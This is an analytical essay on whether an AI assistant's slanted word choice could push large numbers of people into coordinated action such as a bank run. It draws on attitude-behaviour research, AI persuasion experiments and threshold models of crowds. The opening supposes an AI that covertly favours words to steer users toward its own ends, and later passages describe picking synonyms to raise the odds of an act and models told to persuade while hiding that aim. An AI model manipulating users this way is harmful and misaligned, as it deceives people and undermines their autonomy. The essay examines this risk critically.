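# The gap between shifted attitudes and synchronized, specific action

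## What must be added to a change of opinion to get a coordinated act?

Lexical steering is the practice of influencing people by changing which words they meet and use, without stating a request. Advertisers and governments practised it long before computers. It has become a concern in AI safety because a single conversational system now supplies words to very many people. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI had given the same round number in September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each user is a separate person, that is about one person in seven.

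The worry is that such a system, through someone's design, an accident of training or aims of its own, favors certain words in all its conversations. It might call a bank's lending "aggressive" when "ambitious" would also fit. Readers would pick up the words (researchers have measured changes of this kind in people's vocabulary), and their opinions would shift to match the words' connotations. Eventually, a great many people would serve the system's ends while believing the idea was their own. They would be unlikely to notice, because no single sentence would contain an order they could refuse or a false claim they could check.

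An online discussion of what its participants call "sum-threshold attacks" describes the mechanism more precisely. The attacker spreads a large influence over many channels so that the influence through each is too small to attract attention. Suppose Alice sends Bob a list of 100 numbers, each with a little random noise in it, and the messenger wants to raise the total. If he adds 100 to the first number, Bob will notice at once, but if he adds 1 to every number, the total rises by the same amount and Bob can attribute each discrepancy to noise. One participant observed that if Bob suspects what the messenger is trying to do, he can add up the discrepancies and compare the sum with what noise would produce. With independent noise of about 1 in each number, the noise in the total is only about 10, so an excess of 100 would stand out clearly. The reply was that victims often do not know which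 total to check, or lack the means to check it.

Another participant applied the idea to text, as a plot for science fiction. An AI models its readers so well that, for any word with a synonym, it can estimate how likely a reader is to do some act X after reading either version. It goes through the whole text, keeping the word with the higher probability each time. The finished passage means roughly what it would have meant anyway, but the AI has chosen every optional word to make X more likely.

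The same commenter did not expect this to work, for two reasons. A reader's surroundings contain too much noise for anyone to predict such small effects, and the effect of a whole text is unlikely to be the sum of the effects of its words. The second doubt is more serious, because choosing word by word finds the best text only if the effects add up. A passage with 100 two-way choices has about 10^30 possible versions, and if "aggressive" repels readers in a sentence about lending but reassures them in one about treating a tumour, the right choice at one place depends on the choices at all the others. The doubt about noise is strong for a single reader but weaker for a population. By the usual rule for sample sizes, showing that one synonym raises a 50 per cent chance of doing X by 0.1 percentage points takes about four million readers for each version. A system with a billion users has enough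 readers, but it would also have to observe whether they did X, and most of what people do happens outside the chat window.

A separate objection is that even if the words do change opinions, concerted action would not follow. One of the discussion's own examples is a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of computers overload a server by sending it ordinary-looking requests at the same time. The attacker can arrange this because he controls the machines. A system that tilts word choice has no such control over people. It may leave a million people thinking worse of a bank, but each of them must still decide whether to act, what to do, and on which day, with no assurance that anyone else will join in. On this view, a change of opinion falls far short of the synchronized specific action that the fear requires, in which many people do the same thing to the same target within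 the same short period.

### Opinions, decisions and games

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a customer's distrust of her bank. An intention is a decision to do a particular thing, such as withdraw her money, which she may or may not carry out. Behaviour is what she observably does, such as signing the withdrawal slip. Some psychologists count a tendency to act as part of an attitude. The narrower sense, evaluation alone, is more useful here because the wider one assumes a link between attitudes and action, which is part of what is in dispute.

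Those terms describe one person at a time. Economists call a situation a game when each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In a coordination game, each person does best by matching what the others do, and more than one match is possible. In the standard example, two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, and collide otherwise. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, so "both left" is one equilibrium and "both right" is another. Knowing everything the drivers want, which is to get home unhurt, doesn't help predict which equilibrium they will reach.

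The options need not be equally good or equally safe. In the version economists call the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare, because he would catch nothing if he hunted the stag alone. Strikes and uprisings have the same structure, but with a much worse penalty for the person who turns up alone.

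### A town of 1,000 depositors

Take an invented town with one bank and 1,000 depositors, each with £1,000 in it. The bank keeps £200,000 in its vault and has lent out the other £800,000, of which borrowers repay £20,000 every evening. All 1,000 depositors distrust the bank. Going to the counter costs a depositor £20 in lost wages. If more than 200 people come on the same day, the vault runs dry, the bank closes for good and its loans sell for half their value, which leaves £500 for each of the 800 people it has not paid. A depositor can then expect to end up with the following:

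| | Nobody else goes | Everybody else goes |
|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | £1,000 | £500 |
| She goes to the counter | £980 | £580 |

The £580 is an average. In a queue of 1,000, she has a one in five chance of reaching the counter in time to get her full £1,000 and a four in five chance of getting £500. The trip costs her £20 either way.

This is a coordination game with two equilibria. If everyone else stays at home, a depositor who goes to the bank loses £20. If everyone else runs, she can expect to be £80 worse off staying at home than joining the queue. Suppose she gives a probability *q* to a full run and 1 − *q* to no run at all. She should go if 80*q* > 20(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above one in five. More generally, if she loses *c* by acting alone and gains *g* by joining the crowd, she should act when *q* > *c*/(*c* + *g*). For a worker who could lose her job by striking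 alone, *c* might be nine times *g*, so she would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the others will strike.

That inequality does not include her opinion of the bank's managers. Whether she admires or despises them, she should run if she thinks the chance of a run is better than one in five, and stay at home if she thinks it is lower. Distrust can have an indirect effect, since people who distrust a bank may find it easier to imagine that others do too. But the town is equally distrustful in both equilibria, and a run happens in only one of them.

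For the run to happen, the depositors need five things besides distrust: a motive, a personal plan, an expectation that enough others will act, a common target and a common time. With all five, 1,000 people stand outside the bank at nine on Monday, the first 200 get their money, and the bank shuts its doors. If any one of the five is missing, the outcome is different.

A motive is a reason for a particular person to do a particular act, given what she would gain and lose by it. Suppose the government guarantees every deposit in full. Just as many people distrust the bank as before, but a depositor who stays at home during a run now keeps her £1,000, while going to the bank would still cost her £20. She has nothing to gain by going, whatever other depositors do, so she can distrust the bank for years and still sensibly leave her savings there.

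In this case there is again no guarantee, and the depositors lack a personal plan, meaning a decision about when, where and how to withdraw their money. Each of them intends to do it soon, but the passbook is in a drawer somewhere and the bank shuts at three, an hour before the factory shift ends. On Monday 60 people manage to come. The bank pays them £60,000 and opens as usual on Tuesday.

Suppose everyone now has a plan to go to the bank on Monday at nine if a run seems likely enough to be worth the trip. They still don't expect others to act. Each depositor has kept her distrust to herself, assumes her neighbours are satisfied customers, and puts the chance of a run at one in ten. That is below the one in five that would justify the trip, so she stays at home, as do the other 999, who have reasoned the same way. None of them has made a mistake in the reasoning, and the absence of a run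 on Monday seems to confirm their estimate. A public show of hands might have caused a run by revealing how many of them distrusted the bank.

The need for a common target is easier to see in a town with six such banks. Each depositor has £1,000 in every one and distrusts all six equally. On Monday the whole town goes out to withdraw, each person from whichever bank comes to mind first. About 167 people reach each counter, and each bank can pay 200, so all six survive. The banks would also be safe if people disagreed about what to do, with most of the town writing to the newspaper and only a few dozen people withdrawing.

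The last thing to add is timing. If every depositor in the town with one bank carries out her plan on a day that suits her, and 20 people come to the counter on each of 50 working days, the bank pays all 1,000 in full. The evening repayments cover the withdrawals exactly for the first 40 days, and cash in the vault covers them for the last ten.

By the same arithmetic, the synonym-picking AI would achieve little here even if it worked as described. Suppose each depositor has a 1 per cent chance of withdrawing on any given day, and well-chosen words double it. The average number of withdrawals rises from ten a day to twenty. That would be an excellent result for an advertiser, but as long as the depositors decide independently, it is practically impossible that more than 200 will come on the same day. The calculation fails once people can see a queue forming, because they no longer decide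 independently.

A single cause can meet several of the five requirements. A rumour that the bank will close for good at noon on Monday gives the town a motive, a target and a time, and if everyone knows that everyone has heard it, it also gives them the expectation. So the length of the list is not enough to support the objection. Anyone raising it must show that word choice cannot supply the missing items and that nothing else is likely to supply them in the system's favour.

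It also applies only to outcomes that need synchrony. Participants in a run, a strike or an uprising get the whole result if enough of them act at once, but below that number they achieve little and may be worse off for having tried. Other outcomes build up gradually, without a threshold. A purchase counts for the seller whether or not anyone else buys that day, and a custom can fade as people drop it one at a time over 30 years. Votes belong here too, although they fall on one day, because the law fixes the day and the list of candidates, and each ballot counts without the voter having to expect anything of the others. For these outcomes, a small shift in opinion can produce a small shift in the result, which may be enough to decide a close election. The same institution can be vulnerable in both ways. In the 50-day version of the story, the bank loses all its depositors without a run, and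 none of them loses any money.

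## Does changing an attitude change what people do?

Psychologists have been asking since the 1930s how often real people fail to act on their attitudes, like the depositors in the invented town who distrust their bank but leave their money in it. The best-known early study is Richard LaPiere's, published in 1934. He toured the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling, and noted how hotels and restaurants treated them. Only one of the 250 establishments they visited turned them away, as Armitage and Christian recount in *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (2003). LaPiere then wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not.

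The result is memorable but a poor test of whether attitudes guide behaviour. About half of the establishments never answered the letter. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) repeats Dillehay's 1973 criticism that the person who answered may not have been the person who served the couple. The letter also asked what the establishment would do, not what anyone there thought of Chinese people, so the replies are closer to statements of policy than to attitudes. And since all but one of the places served the couple, there was almost no variation in behaviour for any measure of prejudice to predict.

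Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists have misread LaPiere. On their account, an attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and LaPiere exposed how badly a questionnaire measures it. If they are right, the hotel staff showed their attitudes when they served the couple, and the letters measured those attitudes badly.

Howerton, Meltzer and Olson ran a modern version in 2012, described by Ajzen and colleagues. They asked bed and breakfasts about booking a honeymoon. Owners contacted by email refused or ignored men in same-gender relationships more often than men in heterosexual ones, with no such difference for women. A different sample of owners, contacted by telephone, accepted every caller. Refusing someone is easier in writing than aloud, so the gap between the email and telephone results may reflect the pressure of a live conversation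 as much as the owners' attitudes.

Measuring the attitude and the act in the same person avoids comparing one person's attitude with another's behavior. In 1937, Corey asked college students what they thought of cheating, then let them mark their own tests to see who cheated. The correlation was 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a value near 0 means that knowing someone's attitude is almost no help in predicting what they will do. Wicker reviewed 42 studies in 1969 and found an average correlation of about 0.15, with few above 0.30.

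A correlation of 0.15 is weak. Suppose that half of a bank's customers distrust it and half of all its customers close their accounts within a year. With that correlation, 57.5 per cent of the distrustful customers would close their accounts, compared with 42.5 per cent of the others. Wicker came to doubt that people have stable attitudes at all.

Later research found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38, which in the same example means 69 per cent against 31. The correlation was higher when people were certain of their attitude, had held it steadily, or had formed it through direct experience.

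Attitudes formed without direct experience, such as those someone picks up from an assistant's choice of words, predict behavior less well. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, some participants tried out five types of puzzle, while others only heard the puzzles described and saw solved examples. Everyone then had 15 minutes to play with whichever puzzles they liked. Stated interest correlated with their choices at a little over 0.5 among people who had tried the puzzles and about 0.2 among those who had only heard about them. A customer who distrusts a bank because it once lost her deposit is therefore more likely to act on her distrust than one who has only read the word "aggressive" many times.

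### Matching the attitude to the act

Much of the early disappointment with how well attitudes predicted behavior came from comparing general attitudes with specific actions. For example, researchers would measure white students' attitudes to Black Americans in general, then test whether those attitudes predicted how the students responded when a Black student signed, or refused to sign, a petition for longer library hours. But even a prejudiced student's response may depend on whether they want the library to stay open longer.

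*Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) proposed defining both attitudes and acts by four elements: the target, the action, the context and the time. This became the compatibility principle, which holds that an attitude predicts an act well when the measures of both specify the same four elements. The question "Do you trust the bank?" specifies only a target, while "What would you think of withdrawing your savings at the High Street branch next Monday?" specifies all four. In the studies reviewed in the paper, strong correlations appeared only where at least the target and the action matched.

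Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 married women in an American Midwestern city for two years. A woman's general attitude to contraception barely predicted whether she took the pill. Armitage and Christian report a correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.57 for a more specific measure of attitude. If half the women had favourable attitudes and half took the pill, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54 per cent of those with favourable attitudes took it, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. At 0.57, the figures would be about 79 and 21 per cent.

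The researchers also followed whether the women had a child. Attitudes and intentions predicted outcomes less well when those outcomes depended on events beyond the woman's control, and when the behaviour was measured two years after the questionnaire rather than one. A bank run poses the same difficulty of control, since a depositor does not control how many of her neighbours turn up.

The best evidence for the principle comes from studies that varied only how closely the attitude measured matched the behavior. Kraus found eight such studies. Ajzen and colleagues report that in these studies, attitudes toward the specific act correlated with doing it at 0.54, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes.

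Part of the higher number comes from the way the question is worded. Asking a woman what she thinks of taking the pill over the coming months is close to asking whether she intends to take it. So the principle shows that an opinion has to be about an act to be much use for predicting it, but it doesn't show that opinions in the ordinary sense are powerful. The opinion that the bank is reckless or greedy isn't about any act, so it is not much use for predicting what people will do.

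General attitudes do predict a person's behaviour across many different acts taken together. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and about 100 religious behaviours. The attitudes were poor predictors of most single behaviours, but correlated at between 0.61 and 0.71 with a score that combined all 100. This is because, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone had recognised in 1931, two people can be equally favourable to something but express it differently, as when one churchgoer gives money and another organises the picnic.

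The same would be true of distrust in a bank. One customer complains to the manager, another warns her nephew, a third votes for the candidate who promises stricter regulation, and a fourth puts her next bonus somewhere else. If words alone made a whole town slightly more distrustful, and if distrust has the effect these correlations suggest, people would do a little more of all these things, spread over months. The bank could lose a good deal of business that way, but very few extra people would come to the counter on one particular Monday.

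Some findings make the gap look narrower for a bank run, where depositors have their savings at stake, than for the average study in Wicker's review. In 1982 Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposed exam that they would have to pass to graduate, then gave them chances to sign a petition against it, volunteer to help the campaign, and pledge hours of work. Attitudes correlated with the individual acts at between 0.24 and 0.42 among the third of students with the least at stake, and at between 0.60 and 0.74 among the third with the most.

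A general attitude can also affect a specific act indirectly. In the psychologist Russell Fazio's model, a strong attitude that comes to mind easily affects how a person interprets new information. Someone who already distrusts the bank will notice what is wrong with it, and may be quicker to believe a rumour that it is failing. In a study of the 1984 American presidential election, Fazio and Williams timed people's answers to questions about the two candidates. The attitudes of those who answered faster were better predictors of how they voted several months later.

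Ajzen and colleagues are not convinced that this explains the weak correlations in the older research. People surely have strong feelings about their jobs and unions, yet those feelings poorly predicted who would miss work or attend union meetings. Still, lexical steering could affect behavior indirectly. A tilt in wording that causes no withdrawals this year could make people react more sharply to bad news next year, if the resulting attitude is strong enough to last.

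### From deciding to doing

Suppose the depositor is now distrustful enough that she intends to withdraw her money. Psychologists have treated intention as the link between attitude and behaviour since the 1970s. This link matters more when the behaviour takes effort. Bagozzi, Yi and Baumgartner (1990), in *The Level of Effort Required for Behaviour as a Moderator*, varied how much effort a behaviour required of 166 business students. When it required substantial effort, attitudes affected behaviour only indirectly, and intentions were a strong link between the two.

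Attitude is also only one influence on intention. In Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, the others are the social pressure a person feels and how much control she believes she has over the act. A depositor may favour withdrawing her savings but not intend to, because her brother works at the bank or she can't get there before it closes. Armitage and Christian cite a review of 185 studies in which the theory accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in people's intentions and 27 per cent of the variation in what they did.

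Intentions predict behaviour better than general attitudes do. Sheeran pooled earlier meta-analyses in 2002 and found an overall correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. But this correlation reflects differences between people, and whatever gave one person a firmer intention, such as more free time, may also have made the act easier for them. It therefore does not establish that strengthening someone's intention will change their behaviour to match.

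In a 2006 study summarised by Ajzen and colleagues, Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the usual conventions, and behaviour changed by 0.36, which is small to medium. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the untreated group, but outdid only about 64 per cent of them in behaviour. The behaviour figure leaves out attempts at persuasion that failed to change intentions.

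Some of the loss comes with time. In one analysis of research on condom use, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when researchers checked after a month and at 0.12 after a year. People also change their minds. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow asked undergraduates twice, five weeks apart, whether they intended to study over the winter vacation. The correlation between intentions and the days they actually studied was 0.58 for students whose answers stayed about the same and 0.08 for those whose answers changed.

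Fading intentions are a problem for any influence that builds up slowly. If slightly slanted wording leads a few more people each week to decide to withdraw their money, those who decided in January will be changing their minds or forgetting by June, while others are still deciding. The number who intend to act on a given day could stay low even if most of the town has that intention at some point in the year.

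Intentions can also be too vague to predict a specific action, as with "I must do something about that bank." Among managers in an exercise programme, Kerner and Grossman found a correlation of only 0.21 between their intention to exercise over the next 12 months and how often they did the specific exercise the programme had prescribed.

An implementation intention is meant to deal with these failures. It specifies when, where and how a person will act, usually in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". A depositor might decide that when the noon whistle blows on Monday, she will walk to the High Street branch with her passbook. Choosing the time in advance lets her spot obstacles such as the bank's early closing. She also doesn't need to keep the decision in mind all weekend, because the whistle will remind her.

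Her plan contains all four elements of the compatibility principle, but it does nothing to make the other depositors choose the same Monday.

### Chatbots that ask people to act

Until recently, research on AI persuasion measured attitudes almost exclusively. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part in both.

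The researchers randomly gave each participant one of eight real petitions from campaigning organisations, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. About four in five then had a text conversation with a leading AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that purpose. The rest, a control group, chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants in a survey whether they wanted to sign. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to the petition form, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and press the button.

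The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. The team's review of other randomised experiments on petitions suggests that these increases are at least as large as those face-to-face canvassing and direct messages usually achieve, though the experiments vary widely in method and setting.

The conversations also affected what people did with money. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus than the control group did, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to let it keep the money they had raised when offered the chance to switch to another charity. In the second, participants were 6.1 points more likely to choose it for a 25p donation. The effect was weakest on the one tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation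 3p a click. Persuasion added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear link between how much a kind of conversation improved people's opinion of the petition and how much it increased signing. One would expect a link if the conversations got people to sign by improving their opinion. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

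Those two numbers are weaker evidence than they may seem. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.18 from eight data points runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect. And because the comparison is between types of conversation, it cannot show that a person's opinion made no difference to whether she signed.

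The findings about information are more convincing because they are consistent across both experiments. In the first experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations when the researchers told the models to supply facts and evidence about the issue, compared with 0.07 under other prompts. The effect on signing was about the same, at 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Opinions also changed most in conversations from which people said they had learned a lot, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The corresponding correlations with signing were slightly negative and too small to be meaningful.

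All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing. The most effective (23.7 points) described the other seven to the model and let it choose among them during the conversation. The next was implementation intentions (21.2 points), in which the model helped people plan when, where and how they would act. In the third, commitment escalation (20.6 points), the model led people from values they shared with the campaign to a stated intention and then a pledge. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective (16.2 points). The other four strategies were appealing to empathy and outrage, telling people that they were the sort who act on their values, asking them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing, and explaining what one person's action could achieve.

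The good result for implementation intentions is hard to interpret. The form was available as soon as the conversation ended, so people had almost no time to forget, get distracted or miss the opportunity, the problems planning is supposed to solve. A better test would make participants wait a week before they could sign.

The strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. At least one strategy therefore raised signing by 16 points or more while barely changing opinions. An AI system may be able to get people to act without changing their minds first, which should trouble anyone who is reassured by the weak link between attitudes and behaviour. But the AI did this by asking people to sign. Lexical steering doesn't include a request, so it can affect what people do only by changing their attitudes.

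In a further analysis, which they describe as exploratory, Hackenburg and colleagues separated people who already supported the petition from those who did not. Opinions changed mainly among non-supporters, while the effects on action were concentrated among supporters. Political scientists draw the same distinction between persuading people and mobilising them. Many of the additional signatures probably came from people who already agreed but had never been given a petition to sign.

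This suggests how wording could matter without leading directly to action. It could slowly increase the number of people who think badly of the bank, and someone could later ask them to act on that view. Whether that would work depends on whether recent converts respond to a request as readily as people who have held the view for years. The experiments did not test whether they do, and the research on second-hand and unstable attitudes gives some reason to doubt it.

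The same group has since compared AI with professional fundraisers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, an AI that kept to a non-political subject. The researchers had instructed Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

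People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. Claude got 6 percentage points more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave about 13p more each. Part of Claude's advantage may come from the medium, since the canvassers had to type. In the group's earlier experiments on political opinions, AI models lost their lead over coached champion debaters when the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and message length.

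In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the people who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser still gave detectably more than the control group. Effects on opinion in the other experiments had also faded, though not completely. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. Someone who wanted these people to act on a particular day would have to talk to them shortly before it.

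The two studies are the best evidence so far that conversations with AI can change behaviour, but in both the researchers provided nearly everything that the depositors in the invented town had to work out for themselves. The researchers told the AI to get people to do one particular thing for one named organisation, and the opportunity to do it appeared on screen a moment later. They had therefore fixed all four elements of the compatibility principle (action, target, context and time) before the conversation started, whereas a system that only preferred "aggressive" to "ambitious" would have fixed none of them.

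The participants were also paid about £12 an hour to take part. People who meet a persuasive chatbot in ordinary life can close the window, and Hackenburg and colleagues think it may be hard to get the same attention outside a paid survey. The participants also gave up little, either a minute or two and an email address for the petition or part of a pound the researchers had just given them.

Most importantly, participants didn't have to worry about what the others would do. A gift of 50p reaches Save the Children whether or not anyone else gives. A petition carries more weight with more names on it, but a lone signatory loses almost nothing, so she hardly needs to estimate how many others will sign. Estimating how many others will act matters a great deal in a strike or a bank run, but neither study asked people to do anything of that kind.

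## How many others must act before a person joins?

A depositor can sometimes see whether her neighbours have joined a bank run by looking at the queue outside the bank. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) models riots, strikes and similar events as the result of people watching what others do before deciding whether to join. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will. At that point, she begins to see the benefits of joining as greater than the drawbacks. A teacher with tenure risks less by striking than a teacher without it, so her threshold for joining a strike is probably lower. Granovetter calls people with a threshold of zero instigators, because they will act even if nobody else does.

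The 1,000 depositors in the invented town were identical. Granovetter's people differ, and the result depends on exactly how they differ. Let F(x) be the share of a crowd whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. At the next moment, the participants are all those whose thresholds the current crowd satisfies:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

For example, if 60 per cent have joined, the next count will include everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less. Growth stops when F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

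### Nearly identical crowds

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, one person has a threshold of 0 for joining a riot, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 has now seen one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

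If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter still expected newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a madman.

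*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for everyone to join. For every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. The second crowd fails at L = 1 because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or less. A crowd with much lower thresholds can also fail. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each needs to see only one other person act, but nobody will go first.

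Chance alone can create such gaps. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and 100 random residents gather. Granovetter calculated a 37 per cent chance that the gathering includes no instigator, and a 14 per cent chance that it includes one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So at most one person riots in just over half of these gatherings, even though opinion in the city is the same every time.

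Friendships also affect whether a person joins. Suppose people give their friends' behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. A woman with a threshold of 50 per cent would not join if she saw 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 strangers. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, she counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. In simulations that added friendships to the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the most common result was usually one rioter instead of 100.

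Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds spread around the average) increases from zero, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. The jump occurs because a wider spread gives more people low thresholds. At a standard deviation of 12, fewer than five people have thresholds of 5 or less, so the riot stalls before it reaches five people. At 13, about six people do, so the riot can keep growing.

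The average threshold is 25 in every case, so a survey that reported only average opinion would not show whether a crowd will produce four rioters or 100. If a widely used assistant made people's views more alike, it would reduce the spread of thresholds and make a riot less likely in a crowd like this one.

### A campaign that lowers every threshold

Suppose 100 customers of a bank would each join a picket outside it once a certain number of others had. Their thresholds run from 5 to 104, with one person at each number, so those above 99 would stay away even if all the others came. A campaign of slanted wording gradually makes them all think worse of the bank, and each step lowers everyone's threshold by one.

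After four steps, the thresholds run from 1 to 100 and nobody is picketing. The fifth step lowers the keenest customer's threshold to 0, which makes her an instigator. She starts picketing the bank, the customer with a threshold of 1 joins her, and soon all 100 are there. Each step shifted opinion by the same amount, but only the fifth changed what people did.

To predict the date of the picket, the campaigner would need to know the thresholds of the few people closest to acting. Suppose the customer with a threshold of 5 never uses the assistant, so the campaign doesn't reach her. After five steps the lowest threshold in the crowd is 1, so nobody acts. At the sixth step everybody joins. Missing one person out of 100 has delayed the picket by a step while hardly changing the average threshold.

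In this model, lowering thresholds never makes a crowd smaller, so a patient campaigner can keep lowering them until something happens. A campaigner who doesn't mind where it happens has better odds. Granovetter points out that if each gathering has a one in ten chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten gatherings has a 65 per cent chance of at least one large riot. A system that slightly lowered thresholds in thousands of towns might well set off a picket somewhere, though nobody could predict which town.

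The example favors the campaign by assuming that a worse opinion of the bank lowers the threshold for picketing. General attitudes are usually poor predictors of single acts.

### What randomness does to a crowd

In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Someone with a threshold of 5 joins once five others have, and never before. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability. When the crowd just reaches a person's threshold, she has a one-half chance of joining. That chance rises towards one as the crowd grows beyond her threshold and falls towards zero if the crowd is well short of it. At the level of randomness they used most often, someone whose threshold is ten points above the current turnout has about a 12 per cent chance of taking part at any given moment. People can also drop out after joining.

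Randomness made crowds easier to predict when Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone always acted before their threshold was met and kept the chain going where it would have stopped. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as they were without randomness.

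In a group with too few instigators, randomness can also start a cascade, a chain in which each person who joins brings the total up to the next person's threshold. Macy and Evtushenko call such a random start "spontaneous instigation" and suggest that it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. In their simulations, spontaneous instigation never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

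This weakens the lesson of the picket. The table below applies their formula, with the same amount of randomness, to the bank's 100 customers. The last column ignores moment-to-moment chance fluctuations.

| Steps of the campaign | Average threshold | Pickets if people follow thresholds exactly | Typical number of pickets with some randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 0 | 3 |
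| 2 | 52.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 100 | 88 |

The jump still happens, but now with some warning. A campaigner who watched the number of pickets rise from 3 to 12 could tell that something was building, and so could the bank. How far this applies to real events depends on how many chances people get to act before the number of others they normally require have done so. Customers who walk past the bank every day for a month have many such chances, while workers who vote once on a strike have one.

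### When a single instigator is enough

The mathematics of small and medium-sized crowds was incomplete until Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, derived the probability that a cascade started by one instigator stops at any given size. The derivation assumes that everyone else's threshold is random and that people follow their thresholds exactly.

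In a crowd of 100 where all thresholds are equally likely, Fontanari's formula gives a 37 per cent chance that nobody follows the instigator and only a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. On average, about 12 people take part, including the instigator. In a crowd of a million, the average is about 1,250, or roughly one person in 800. Granovetter's first crowd, with exactly one person at each threshold, would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance.

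A second paper, *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026), corrects part of this mathematics but keeps the result for evenly spread thresholds. It also covers crowds in which very low thresholds are scarcer. Early growth depends on how many new people each participant brings in. If the average is below one, the chain soon dies out, however large the crowd is. With an average of one half, the instigator and all her followers total two people on average. A single instigator can set off something large only if each participant brings in more than one other person on average, and even then the chain may end early by chance.

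A campaign that mostly affects people with middling thresholds would therefore do little to help a lone instigator. Lowering 10,000 people's thresholds from 50 per cent to 40 makes no difference if no third person will join the first two.

An organised group can start with members who will act whatever others do. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) calculates how many such people are needed to bring in everyone else. In a very large population whose thresholds follow a particular bell-shaped distribution centred on 50 per cent, the answer is one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. If slightly fewer people are committed, participation stops at about a quarter of the population, and if slightly more are, everyone joins.

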